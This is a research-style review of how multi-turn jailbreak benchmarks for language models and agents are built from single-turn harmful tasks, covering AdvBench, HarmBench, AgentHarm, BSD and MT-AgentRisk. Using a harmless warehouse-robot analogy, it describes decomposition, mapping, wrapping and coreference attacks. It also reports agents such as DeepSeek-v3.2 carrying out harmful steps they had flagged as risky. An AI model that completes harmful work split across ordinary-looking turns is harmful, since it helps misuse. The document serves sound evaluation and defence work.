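# Building multi-turn adversarial safety tests from single-turn harmful tasks

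## Harmful tasks, conversations and how safety tests score them

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests, including those for help with fraud or writing malware. A safety test checks whether a model still refuses when someone tries to get around that training. Many of the best-known tests put the whole harmful request into one message, but a person who wants to misuse a model can spread the work over many messages, each of which looks ordinary. Researchers have therefore begun to build tests that run over several messages, often starting from the one-message tests, which already contain hundreds of tasks.

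Suppose a warehouse robot takes written instructions and has one standing rule that it must never put the red crate in the locked room. It refuses a direct order to do so. A tester wants to know whether it will comply when the order is split into parts. This harmless example illustrates how the tests work.

### The parts of a single-turn test

The tester first needs a list of harmful tasks, goals that a safety-trained model should refuse to help with. The tester sends each task to the tested model and passes the response to a judge, which decides whether the attempt succeeded. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule or a second model. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful tasks that the judge decides the tested model completed. Many tests also report a refusal rate, the share of tasks on which the model declines at least once.

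All of this takes one turn per task. A turn is one user message and the model's response to it, including any tool use before the user's next message. The single-prompt version of a harmful task states the whole task in one message.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, an early and much-used list of this kind. AdvBench has 500 harmful strings, which the attacker tries to make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions. The paper's premise was that most safety-trained models would not comply if asked directly, so a success would be due to the attack. For the behaviours, an attack succeeds if the model makes a "reasonable attempt" at following the instruction.

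Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, set out to make results from different research groups comparable. Their list has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that come with an image, and they modelled its 200 "standard" behaviours on earlier lists, AdvBench among them. They also fixed the settings of the test. With older judges that searched replies for set phrases, the length at which the tester cut off the reply could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. For a behaviour y they write the rate as

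(1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where xᵢ is one of N test prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's reply, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

### Agents, and tests with tools

AdvBench and HarmBench mostly test what a model writes. An agent is a model that can also act, by searching the web, running code, editing files or sending email, and it may take many such steps before it reports back. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 explicitly malicious tasks for agents, or 440 with variants, in 11 categories of harm. Each task requires two to eight different tools. The tools are imitations that return prepared results, so no real email is sent during a test. Most of the grading uses hand-written checks, such as whether the agent called the right function with the right details, and an agent that passes only some checks gets partial credit.

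An AgentHarm task has many steps but only one turn. The user sends a single message, and the agent works until it stops. Andriushchenko and colleagues list this single-turn format among the limitations of their test.

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) replaced imitation tools with real ones, including a command line, a browser and local copies of websites such as GitLab, all inside a sealed environment. Its 356 tasks cover eight categories of risk. Only some are harmful tasks in the sense above, because in others the user means well and the danger comes from a simulated colleague or the agent's own carelessness. The tasks can also involve some back-and-forth with these simulated people. But the harmful tasks state the full objective at the outset, as *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out, so later test builders can divide that objective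 across turns.

### Why refusals and successes need not add up to 100%

Suppose the tester gives the robot ten forbidden jobs, each in one message. The robot refuses three and does not act on them. It refuses a fourth but then does it anyway. It does four more without objecting. It tries to do the last two, also without objecting, but fails because it drops the crate or cannot operate the door.

The refusal rate is 40% and the attack success rate is 50%. One job counts towards both rates and two count towards neither. Those two are capability failures, which *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) defines as tasks that the model neither refuses nor fully completes.

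Published results have the same gap. In the 2024 AgentHarm results, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini refused 22% of the prompts and got a harm score of 62.5%. The harm score is an average that includes partial credit, so it is not quite an attack success rate, but refusals and completed work still leave 15.5 points unaccounted for. The gap is larger in OpenAgentSafety, where about 35% to 49% of tasks, depending on the model, ended before the agent could do anything unsafe, typically because it got lost on a website or could not log in. Vijayvargiya and colleagues exclude those tasks when calculating unsafe rates, so the 49% unsafe rate they report for Claude Sonnet 4 corresponds to roughly 30% of all tasks.

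A single metric is easy to misread. An agent that never refuses a harmful task but always fails to complete it has an attack success rate of zero, even though its safety training played no part. AgentHarm addresses this by pairing each harmful task with a harmless one on the same subject. If the agent also fails the harmless task, its failure on the harmful one is little evidence about its safety training.

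### What the judge counts

The ten jobs also produce different attack success rates under different scoring rules, although the robot's behaviour stays the same.

| What the robot did | Jobs | Successes if the job must be finished | Successes if a clear attempt is enough | Successes if any reply without a refusal phrase counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined and stopped | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Declined, then did the job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
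| Did the job without protest | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tried and failed | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Attack success rate** | | **50%** | **70%** | **60%** |

Kothamasu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the harmful task is finished. HarmBench requires only a clear attempt, so a malicious script counts even if it contains errors. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's ability from its safeguards, and they also expect a judge to recognise replies that refuse first and then comply. The rule suits a chat test, but in a test of agents it would count every capability failure of the kind in the table as a success. Li and colleagues' judge gives each task one label, complete, reject or failed, and a rejection at any turn counts as a rejection. Taken literally, this means the robot's half-hearted refusal would no longer count as a success, and the attack success rate would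 fall to 40%.

Researchers have used the rule in the last column, crude as it looks, and Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how far it can mislead in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a way of wording or presenting a request so that the model drops its refusal. For one of the eight jailbreaks they tried, they translated AdvBench requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, sent them to three open models, and translated the replies back into English. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the cases as successes. The figure was 2.7% when a model instead scored how specific and convincing each reply was. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 neither refused nor answered. In those, the model had taken its task to be translation and had returned the request in English.

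Judges can also miss unsafe behaviour. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had two experts read 100 runs by an agent based on GPT-4o. The experts found unsafe behaviour in 71.7% of the runs, while GPT-4.1, acting as judge, found it in 35.9%. The judge tended to miss cases in which the agent made the tool calls without first agreeing in words. It also mistook temporary error messages for failure of the whole task. For this reason, OpenAgentSafety adds scripts that inspect the files, databases and websites after the agent has finished. These scripts cannot detect failed attempts, so they cannot replace a judge that reads the run.

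Some automated judges agree well with people, at least on chat replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges on two human-labelled datasets. A judge called JADES performed best, and the judges from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, another chat benchmark, also did consistently well. Two studies may still report different rates only because they used different judges.

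### The attacker behind the number

In security, a threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give a threat model for jailbreaks three components: criteria for which responses count as a success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works, including the attacker's resources and information. On this view, the judge is an imperfect stand-in for the criteria, the task list is a sample of the goals, and the attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability. Comparing two rates makes sense when the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test measures its own accurately.

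The number of attempts is one condition that can have a very large effect. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p is 1%, 90 attempts raise that chance to about 60%. They also sent each of 50 requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 100 times without changing the wording. The phrase-matching judge counted at least one success on every request, and the stricter judge did so on half of them. An attacker who can write again after a refusal gets something like these extra attempts, so a comparison between a conversation and a single message should account for them.

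### From one message to several

People normally use chatbots over several turns, which *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) gives as a reason for longer tests. *HAICOSYSTEM* (2024), a simulation of users and AI agents, cut conversations to one turn in 39 scenarios built on known jailbreaks and concluded that this gave a biased picture of the risks. Human testers had also used several turns to break defences that were strong against single messages. *SafeMT* (2025), a test of models that handle images as well as text, found that harmful responses generally became more common as dialogues grew longer. Agents seem to follow the same pattern. *Helpful to a Fault* pursued AgentHarm scenarios over several turns and got agents to do substantially more of the illicit work than single prompts did.

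Part of such an increase can come from the scoring. Cao and colleagues, for instance, give a whole dialogue the score of its worst turn, so an extra turn can lower the score but never raise it. This is reasonable when one bad answer is enough to cause harm, but it puts longer dialogues at a disadvantage in comparisons with shorter ones.

Test builders have two ways to produce multi-turn tasks. One is transformation, which means rewriting an existing single-prompt task as several turns with the same goal. In the warehouse example, the tester might use one message to give the red crate a new name and a later message to send it to the locked room by that name. Li and colleagues built their benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, by transforming tasks from OpenAgentSafety and other collections.

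The alternative is a designed task, which needs several dependent steps from the start, each ordinary by itself. Here the tester would invent a larger job in which the robot has to collect a key, clear a doorway and then move everything from bay four, including the red crate. Kothamasu and colleagues built DecompBench this way. A subtask is a step as the tested model receives it, and the decomposer is the model or person that divides the task.

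Kothamasu and colleagues chose the second route because they doubt that borrowed tasks, which were written for a single message, can be divided cleanly. One piece may still reveal the aim, or the task may be divided in a way no real attacker would use. Their doubt is reasonable for a short order like the one about the red crate, which has no natural stages. But a task designed with stages can also be unrealistic, because its author had to imagine how an attacker would work. Both kinds of task need checking against documented misuse, such as the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers divided a cyberattack into phases and subtasks.

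## Choosing the harmful tasks to start from

Transformation and design both begin with a choice of harmful tasks, and that choice limits what testers can learn from the finished test. Suppose the warehouse robot already puts the red crate in the locked room whenever someone tells it to. Splitting the order over five messages will also get the crate into the room, but the tester will learn little about the effect of splitting because the robot already obeyed the single order. Most real cases are less extreme. For example, GPT-4o mini's refusal rate on AgentHarm is 22%, so splitting the tasks can lower it by at most 22 percentage points.

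A task can also be too easy to need dividing. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can then run this open-weight model privately and remove its refusals with a little extra training. If such a model can do the harmful task, an attacker has no reason to split it into pieces and send them to a company that may be watching.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, found both problems in popular task lists. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, solved more than 90% of the HarmBench tasks with minimal prompting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered, without refusing, more than 99.9% of WMDP, a multiple-choice test on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. This is not a serious failing in the two models, because WMDP's designers deliberately asked about topics related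 to dangerous knowledge and avoided the most dangerous parts.

### Three criteria and 4,800 candidates

The alternative that Brown and colleagues propose is a procedure for generating questions, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). The name refers to defences that track a user's requests over time, which the questions also serve to test. A BSD question has to meet three criteria:

- Weak models cannot answer it. A weak model here is an open-weight model without safeguards, which the attacker can run at home.
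- Strong models refuse it. A strong model is a more capable one that the attacker can reach only through its provider.
- A strong model without safeguards could answer it. Otherwise a failed attack might only mean that the question was beyond any model.

Kothamasu and colleagues set a difficulty requirement like the first of these for DecompBench.

GPT-4.1 first rewrites WMDP questions into harder, more harmful ones on the same topics. Three filters then apply the criteria in reverse order, one criterion per filter.

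| Stage | Biology questions left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 writes candidates | 4,800 | |
| Several strong models without safeguards agree on the answer | 4,042 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses the question | 1,227 | 30% |
| Weak models answer wrongly in at least four of five runs | 50 | 4% |

The weak models in the last filter were Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x22B. The paper's appendix gives a different starting number, 7,500 candidates over three rounds. Those rounds produced 57 questions, and the researchers then dropped the seven that most resembled others. With either starting number, about 1% of the candidates or fewer survived.

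The last filter removed about 96% of the questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused. Lucky guesses explain only part of that loss. A model guessing at random among four options would get about 63% of the questions wrong in at least four of five runs, so guessing alone would have left nearly 780 questions. Models that anyone can download could probably answer most of the questions Claude refused in this pool, so a test built from all the refused questions would mostly have measured attacks that people don't need to get the answers.

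Other sources of questions did even worse. Brown and colleagues tried difficult mathematics problems and standard jailbreak lists, and found no questions in either that were both hard enough and refused by models. They obtained 15 cybersecurity questions, but models refused these less often than the biology questions, and the attacks gained less on them.

### Misuse uplift

Some of the successes in an attack success rate may have been possible without the strong model. Misuse uplift subtracts them:

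Δ = r_attack − r_weak.

Here r_attack is the share of harmful tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone.

Suppose a warehouse has 100 forbidden jobs. The attacker's small robot finishes 20 of them alone. When the attacker also gives the large robot a series of ordinary-looking orders, the two robots finish 55, so the uplift Δ is 55% − 20%, or 35 percentage points. A year later the attacker buys a better small robot, which finishes 50 jobs alone. If the combined total is still 55, the uplift has fallen to 5 points, although the large robot behaves exactly as before and the attack success rate is still 55%.

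Multiple-choice questions add a complication because a model can get some of them right by guessing. BSD's published examples have four options, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B, the usual weak model in the BSD experiments, scores no better than chance.

### Decomposition compared with other attacks

BSD's decomposition attack has three steps. The weak model turns the question into several harmless-looking ones. The strong model answers each of them separately, without ever receiving the original question. The weak model then reads the answers and chooses an option for the original question.

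Brown and colleagues compared decomposition with several jailbreaks, including Crescendo, which works towards the request gradually over a conversation. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, 13.0% with Crescendo and 45.3% with decomposition.

Decomposition's uplift on GPT-5 is about 20 points, measured from the 25% that an attacker could get by guessing. The 44-point gap between decomposition and direct questions overstates the uplift, because refusals count as wrong answers and push the direct score far below chance. Crescendo's uplift is negative, since an attacker would have scored higher by guessing.

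The pattern is less clear on six older models. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers for the best of three single-message jailbreaks, Crescendo, and the better-developed version of the decomposition attack. That version uses a decomposer fine-tuned on 700 examples of how to divide harmless questions.

| Strong model | Best single-message jailbreak | Crescendo | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
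| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.7 | 20.7 | 46.0 |
| o3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 68.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3 | 52.7 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 70.7 | 65.3 | 74.0 |
| o1-preview | 76.0 | 54.0 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini | 84.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

Decomposition clearly beats the other attacks only on o3, which refused more than 90% of the questions when asked directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused just as often, but a single-message jailbreak worked as well on it as decomposition did. o3-mini routinely answered the questions when asked directly, and every attack on it scored above 80%, so its results provide almost no evidence about whether dividing a question helps.

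Each attack had the same limit of twelve calls to the strong model per question, but the comparison favoured decomposition in another way. Crescendo and two of the single-message jailbreaks reworded only the question and left the four answer options unchanged. Options written for a harmful question can reveal its purpose, and the decomposition attack did not have to show them in their original form. Some of Crescendo's poor score on GPT-5 may come from this adaptation to multiple choice, because its inventors designed it for open-ended requests.

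Decomposition might also succeed because breaking a hard problem into parts helps a model reason, whether or not the problem is harmful. Brown and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They first had the weak model answer its own sub-questions, and its accuracy did not improve as the number of sub-questions grew. When GPT-4.1 answered them instead, accuracy rose steadily, so the strong model's answers made the difference. They then ran the attack on WMDP, whose questions strong models answer without decomposition, and found that dividing a question gave lower accuracy than asking it directly.

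The second result is more useful for test builders. Dividing a task tends to make the final answer worse, probably because the strong model never receives the whole problem and a weaker one has to assemble the answer. Dividing therefore helps an attacker only when the model would have refused the direct request. If a test starts from tasks that models do not refuse, the divided version can score lower than the single-prompt version, and a careless reader might conclude that the model resists decomposition.

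### A baseline that keeps rising

If a builder finds that a task is too hard for weak models, that finding holds only for the weak models they tried. Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, and the larger model answered 73% of the BSD biology questions alone. It also answered 73% with help from GPT-5, an uplift of zero, and 85% with help from Gemini 2.5, an uplift of 12 points.

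Llama 3.1 405B had a far larger apparent gain from GPT-5, rising from 34% to 71%, partly because its refusals lowered its starting score. A determined attacker would remove those refusals first, which would raise r_weak and shrink the uplift. The baseline model needs to be both weak and free of refusals. Otherwise, the formula will count work that the attacker's own model could have done as uplift from the strong model.

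Open-weight models have since improved further. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in general capability. Its *Open-weight models* (October 2026) puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The lag may be smaller in parts of biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an August 2025 test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, in which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 points below the company's leading closed model. A fixed list of BSD questions therefore goes out of date within months, and a builder would have to rerun the difficulty filter with current models.

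Brown and colleagues argue that the method would remain useful even if the gap between attackers' models and the provider's closed. They say that a provider's faster hardware and better tools could still help an attacker with an equally good model, and that a weak model can serve as a cheap substitute for a person without expertise. The point about speed is sound, but BSD's score counts only correct answers, so it would not measure that advantage. The claim that a weak model can stand in for a person needs evidence from people.

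### What fifty multiple-choice questions can stand for

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), Vaccaro, Song and colleagues propose measuring uplift directly on people as a ratio, U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI), where the people working without AI still have ordinary tools such as web search. This ratio can rank results differently from BSD's subtraction. A rise from 20% to 55% is 35 points and a ratio of 2.75, while a rise from 1% to 5% is 4 points and a ratio of 5. If the starting rate is zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that someone has gained an entirely new ability. A four-option test cannot produce an infinite ratio, because guessing scores 25%, which limits the ratio to 4.

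The multiple-choice format also makes the attacker's task easier than real misuse. BSD's decomposer sees four options, knowing that one is correct, and may use them to plan its sub-questions, so it can check each one in turn. Someone planning real misuse usually has no such list, and still has to carry out the plan after finding the answer.

Two studies of novices suggest that language models can help people much more with answering biology problems than with doing laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little biology experience written and computer-based problems. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work in a laboratory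 for eight weeks on tasks modelled on the production of a virus. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In the laboratory study, participants who had the models tended to get further through the intermediate steps, so the result does not show that the models were useless. A pooled analysis estimated the gain on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both studies used models from 2025 but set different tasks, so the two figures are not directly comparable. They are still a reason not to read a BSD score of 45.3% as a 45.3% chance of successful misuse.

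Agreement between models also doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, and the difficulty filter then tends to keep the affected questions. Suppose the strong models agreed on the wrong answer to 12 of the 1,227 refused questions, and the weak models gave the right one. The weak models would be marked wrong on all 12, so those questions would pass as "difficult" and make up almost a quarter of the final 50.

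Brown and colleagues offer some evidence that the situation is not that bad. Across ten models that rarely refuse, BSD scores correlated strongly with general ability in biology (a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.11 for the WMDP biology questions). But the answer key came from strong models, so other strong models would tend to agree with it even where it was wrong. Having biologists check the 50 answers would be a better test.

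The small number of questions also limits precision. Each question is worth two percentage points, and if the 50 are treated as a random sample, the 45.3% on GPT-5 has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. Repeated runs reduce the noise in the model's replies but not the chance variation in which questions were selected. Decomposition's lead over Crescendo on GPT-5 is larger than this uncertainty can explain, but the 0.7-point gap between decomposition and the best jailbreak on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results need extra caution because it was also the refusal filter. It had already refused each of the 50 questions at least once, so its high refusal rate on them is partly a result of the selection.

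## Rewriting one request as a fixed sequence of turns

The simplest way to turn a single-turn harmful task into a multi-turn test is to write all the messages in advance, so that every tested model receives the same script. The messages stay the same even if the tested model objects, asks a question or makes a mistake. This makes the test easy to repeat and the models easy to compare, but a badly written script will make a model look safer than it is.

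### Early rewrites of chat prompts

In early 2024, *Speak Out of Turn* split a malicious question into several smaller ones and put them to widely used commercial models over successive turns. Either people or models could do the splitting. The researchers aimed only to show that the weakness existed. They had not optimised the attack, and they expected that an optimised one would produce more harmful content.

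In *CoSafe*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) built a larger dataset with a narrower method. They took 1,400 harmful prompts, 100 from each of 14 categories in an existing collection, and had GPT-4 expand each into a three-turn dialogue. The last turn makes the harmful request but refers to part of it with a pronoun or vague phrase that makes sense only given the earlier turns, which linguists call coreference. In the warehouse, the tester would talk about the red crate, then about the locked room, and finally ask the robot to "put it in there."

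Yu and colleagues tested five small open models, and the rewriting raised the share of harmful replies for three of them, most sharply for Llama 2, from 14.5% to 39.4%. The share fell for Mistral, from 16.6% to 15.3%, and for Llama 3, from 34.9% to 11%. Yu and colleagues noticed that Llama 3 refused more of the dialogues, and they suggest that the extra context sometimes helped models avoid an unsafe answer.

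GPT-4 scores each reply for harmlessness, and CoSafe's "attack success rate" measures decreases in that score between the single prompt and the dialogue. Llama 3 has a rate of 30.5%, although its harmful replies became much rarer. The rate cannot be compared with a success rate from HarmBench or AgentHarm.

A rewrite can also change the task. Yu and colleagues read 50 of their dialogues and found three in which the final question had drifted from the original's meaning or lost some of its force. If that proportion holds across the dataset, about 80 of the 1,400 dialogues test something different from the prompts they are meant to match.

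### How MT-AgentRisk rewrites a task

MT-AgentRisk, which Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, extended the approach to agents. They collected 365 single-prompt tasks across five tools: a web browser (140 tasks), the command line (70), a file system (70), a PostgreSQL database (70), and the note-taking application Notion (15). Most of the tasks come from OpenAgentSafety, SafeArena (a test of agents that use websites), and a study of attacks on databases. The Notion tasks were originally harmless, and Li and colleagues made them harmful by hand.

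The transformation has four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the original task, along with descriptions and examples of eight ways to transform one.
2. It picks the way that suits the task best.
3. It writes the turns. Its instructions require the sequence to end in exactly the same outcome as the original task, and each turn to be plausible and executable by itself.
4. The researchers read every sequence. If one has lost the harmful aim or contains a logical inconsistency, they have the model write it again.

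The reading in the fourth step directly addresses the drift that Yu and colleagues found. The finished sequences average 3.19 turns. About half have exactly three, and the longest have seven.

The third step requires only that each turn be plausible, not that it be harmless. An order to copy a forbidden instruction onto a card is plausible and easy to carry out, but anyone who reads the instruction can see what it is for. The reviewers' two criteria do not require harmlessness either.

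### Addition and decomposition

The eight ways of transforming a task fall into two formats. Li and colleagues write the original harmful task as T. In addition, the task stays whole and the user reaches it indirectly:

T → f(T),

where f is the extra layer. The layer can work by mapping, which gives something in the task a new name and then uses that name. It can also work by wrapping, which stores the task in a container or hides it behind a condition and triggers it in a later turn.

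In decomposition, the task is divided and then put back together:

T → t₁, t₂, t₃ → h(t₁, t₂, t₃).

Each t is a subtask, and h is whatever reassembles them. The three subtasks in the formula are only an example. In the composition method, h is an explicit step that joins the pieces. The identity method has no such step, and the harm builds up from the effects of the subtasks as the agent carries them out in order.

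Each of these four methods can be applied to two targets, data files and environment states, which gives eight categories. A sequence that targets data files works on the harmful content directly, for example by writing it to a file. A sequence that targets environment states works through the system's state, such as a stored setting or the command history.

The table shows how an attack in each category could get the red crate into the locked room. The last two columns give the category's share of MT-AgentRisk and its average attack success rate across the six models that Li and colleagues tested.

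| Method and target | In the warehouse | Share of tasks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping, data | The robot enters the red crate in the stock list as "parcel nine", then gets an order to take parcel nine to the locked room | 4.1% | 76.8% |
| Mapping, environment | The robot changes the sign above the crate to "spares", then gets an order to take the spares to the locked room | 11.0% | 72.1% |
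| Wrapping, data | The robot copies the full order onto a card, then gets an order to do what the card says | 41.1% | 71.6% |
| Wrapping, environment | The robot saves the full order as its start-up routine, then gets an order to restart | 13.4% | 68.2% |
| Composition, data | The robot writes half of the order on each of two cards, then gets an order to join the halves and carry out the result | 13.7% | 70.7% |
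| Composition, environment | The robot sets its stored load to the red crate and its stored destination to the locked room, then gets an order to make the stored trip | 4.4% | 75.7% |
| Identity, data | The robot works down a written list, first moving everything in bay four to a trolley and then emptying the trolley into the locked room | 8.2% | 63.4% |
| Identity, environment | The robot unlocks the door, loads a trolley with everything in bay four, and pushes the trolley inside | 4.1% | 71.7% |

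Addition accounts for 69.6% of the sequences and decomposition for 30.4%. MT-AgentRisk therefore mostly tests indirection, and wrapping alone makes up more than half of the benchmark. Only the two identity categories (12.3%, or about 45 tasks) divide a job into steps that the agent simply performs one after another.

This is easy to miss because researchers also use "decomposition" loosely for any multi-turn attack. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how to detect such attacks, describes MT-AgentRisk as a "decomposition attack with no individually harmful turn". By Li and colleagues' own count, about 70% of the sequences are not decompositions. The claim that no turn is individually harmful is also doubtful, because a wrapped task can appear in full in one of the turns.

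One run that Li and colleagues published shows how this can happen. The agent, based on DeepSeek-v3.2, fetched a file in the first turn, read the harmful instruction in it and recognised the threat. It then replied that it would wait for further instructions. When the last turn told it to carry out the instruction, it did so, even though it had rated that step as high-risk, and added a warning afterwards. The harmful aim was visible from the first turn, so the attack cannot have worked by hiding it. The agent may have treated reading, copying and executing as separate requests.

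Some of the published scripts also tell the agent not to finish until the final turn. This keeps the run going until the test is complete, but it may discourage the agent from stopping when it should.

### Success rates by model

Li and colleagues ran each task both as a single prompt and over multiple turns. The table gives the results in percent and the rise in attack success rate in percentage points.

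| Model | Success, single prompt | Success, multi-turn | Rise | Refusals, single prompt | Refusals, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7 | 71.8 | 27.1 | 43.6 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 55.1 | 78.1 | 23.0 | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5 | 39.7 | 14.2 | 66.3 | 50.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.5 | 78.9 | 13.4 | 22.7 | 6.0 |
| Seed 1.6 | 63.3 | 73.2 | 9.9 | 21.9 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 76.2 | 84.9 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 1.1 |

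The average rise was 16.1 points. For most models, refusals fell by slightly more than successes rose, so the transformation turned most of the former refusals into completed tasks and a small share into failures. Li and colleagues examined 302 multi-turn runs that ended in neither a refusal nor a completed task and attributed 74% of them to technical errors.

DeepSeek-v3.2's completion rate rose the least, but it already completed 76.2% of the tasks when asked directly, so its rate could not have risen by more than 24 points. GPT-5.2 was the only model that still refused about half of the tasks after the transformation.

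The effect also depended on the tool. Averaged over the six models, the success rate rose by 28.8 points on command-line tasks but by 8.2 points on browser tasks. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands are easy to chain, which leaves more ways to hide their combined effect. DeepSeek-v3.2's success rate on browser tasks was 80% in both versions.

### Success rates by operator

The eight categories differ less in success rate than the table of methods might suggest. Weighted by the number of tasks, addition succeeded about 71% of the time and decomposition about 70%. Li and colleagues concluded that agents are most vulnerable to sequences that target the environment, because decomposition with that target succeeded 73.7% of the time, the highest rate among the four combinations of format and target. But addition with the same target succeeded only 69.9% of the time, and the weighted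 averages for data sequences and environment sequences are both about 71%.

The extremes in the table, 76.8% for mapping with data and 63.4% for identity with data, come from about 15 and 30 tasks. They are also hard to attribute to the methods, because the model that wrote the sequences chose whichever method seemed best for each task. If it used identity mainly for tasks that are difficult for agents regardless of method, identity would look weak for that reason alone. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to rewrite the same task in several ways and compare the results.

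The figures are also success rates after the transformation, not increases over the single-prompt rates. A category with a high rate may contain tasks that the agents would have completed from a single prompt.

### Does it matter who writes the sequence?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all 365 sequences and was also one of the tested models. To see whether this biased the results, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder write a second set of sequences for a sample of 100 tasks and ran both sets on three models.

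| Tested model | Sequences by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sequences by Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 81% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83% | 78% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude's better grasp of the categories. That may be right, but the gap is widest when Claude is attacked with its own sequences and disappears when Gemini is the target. A model might be especially good at writing messages it would accept itself, and two decomposers are too few to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the choice of decomposer can change a model's score by 14 points, about half of Claude's rise on the full benchmark.

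Claude's success rate on its own sequences was 88% in this sample and 71.8% on all 365 tasks. The sampled tasks seem to have been unusually favourable to the attacker, so the sample's success rates are not directly comparable with the main results.

Li and colleagues also asked four human experts to split each attack over several turns in whatever way would succeed most often, and their sequences worked better than Claude's. On the tasks in that experiment, the success rate rose from 39% with a single prompt to 93% with the experts' sequences. The experts could ignore the eight categories and aim only for success, whereas Claude had to produce a sequence of a prescribed type. Testing with a fixed script written by a model is therefore more likely to underestimate the danger from a skilled attacker than to overestimate it.

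Script length also matters. Li and colleagues varied the number of turns in a separate experiment, which Kothamasu and colleagues later reran.

### Checking the judge

The judge was GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues checked its labels on 309 runs that it had marked complete, using a rule that searched the logs for the actions the task required and, separately, a human reading.

| | Single-prompt runs | Multi-turn runs |
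|---|---|---|
| Marked complete by GPT-4.1 | 156 | 153 |
| Confirmed by the rule | 151 (96.8%) | 143 (93.5%) |
| Confirmed by people | 148 (94.9%) | 141 (92.2%) |

The agreement is high, but the judge was wrong slightly more often on the multi-turn runs, which inflates the gap between the two versions. If the judge's error rates, as found by the human readers, applied to every completed run, the average rise would shrink from 16 points to about 13. This correction is uncertain because it rests on 20 disputed runs.

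The check also covered only runs that GPT-4.1 had marked complete, so it could reveal false successes but not missed ones. GPT-4.1 may have missed some successes, since it missed about half of the unsafe behaviour when it judged runs for OpenAgentSafety. Its instructions there were different, so that finding may not carry over, but checking a sample of runs marked reject or failed would have shown whether it missed successes here.

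### Can a defence learn the script?

Developers can build defences that recognise a fixed benchmark's particular tricks. Li and colleagues developed their own defence, ToolShield. With ToolShield, an agent prepares to use a new tool by reading the documentation, inventing harmful test cases, trying them in a sealed environment, and adding rules based on the results to its instructions. These rules lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 71.8% to 21.9%, and the agent refused none of 170 harmless tasks. LlamaFirewall, an existing defence that screens prompts and code from outside the agent, lowered the success rate of attacks on Claude in the 100-task sample only from 88% to 85%.

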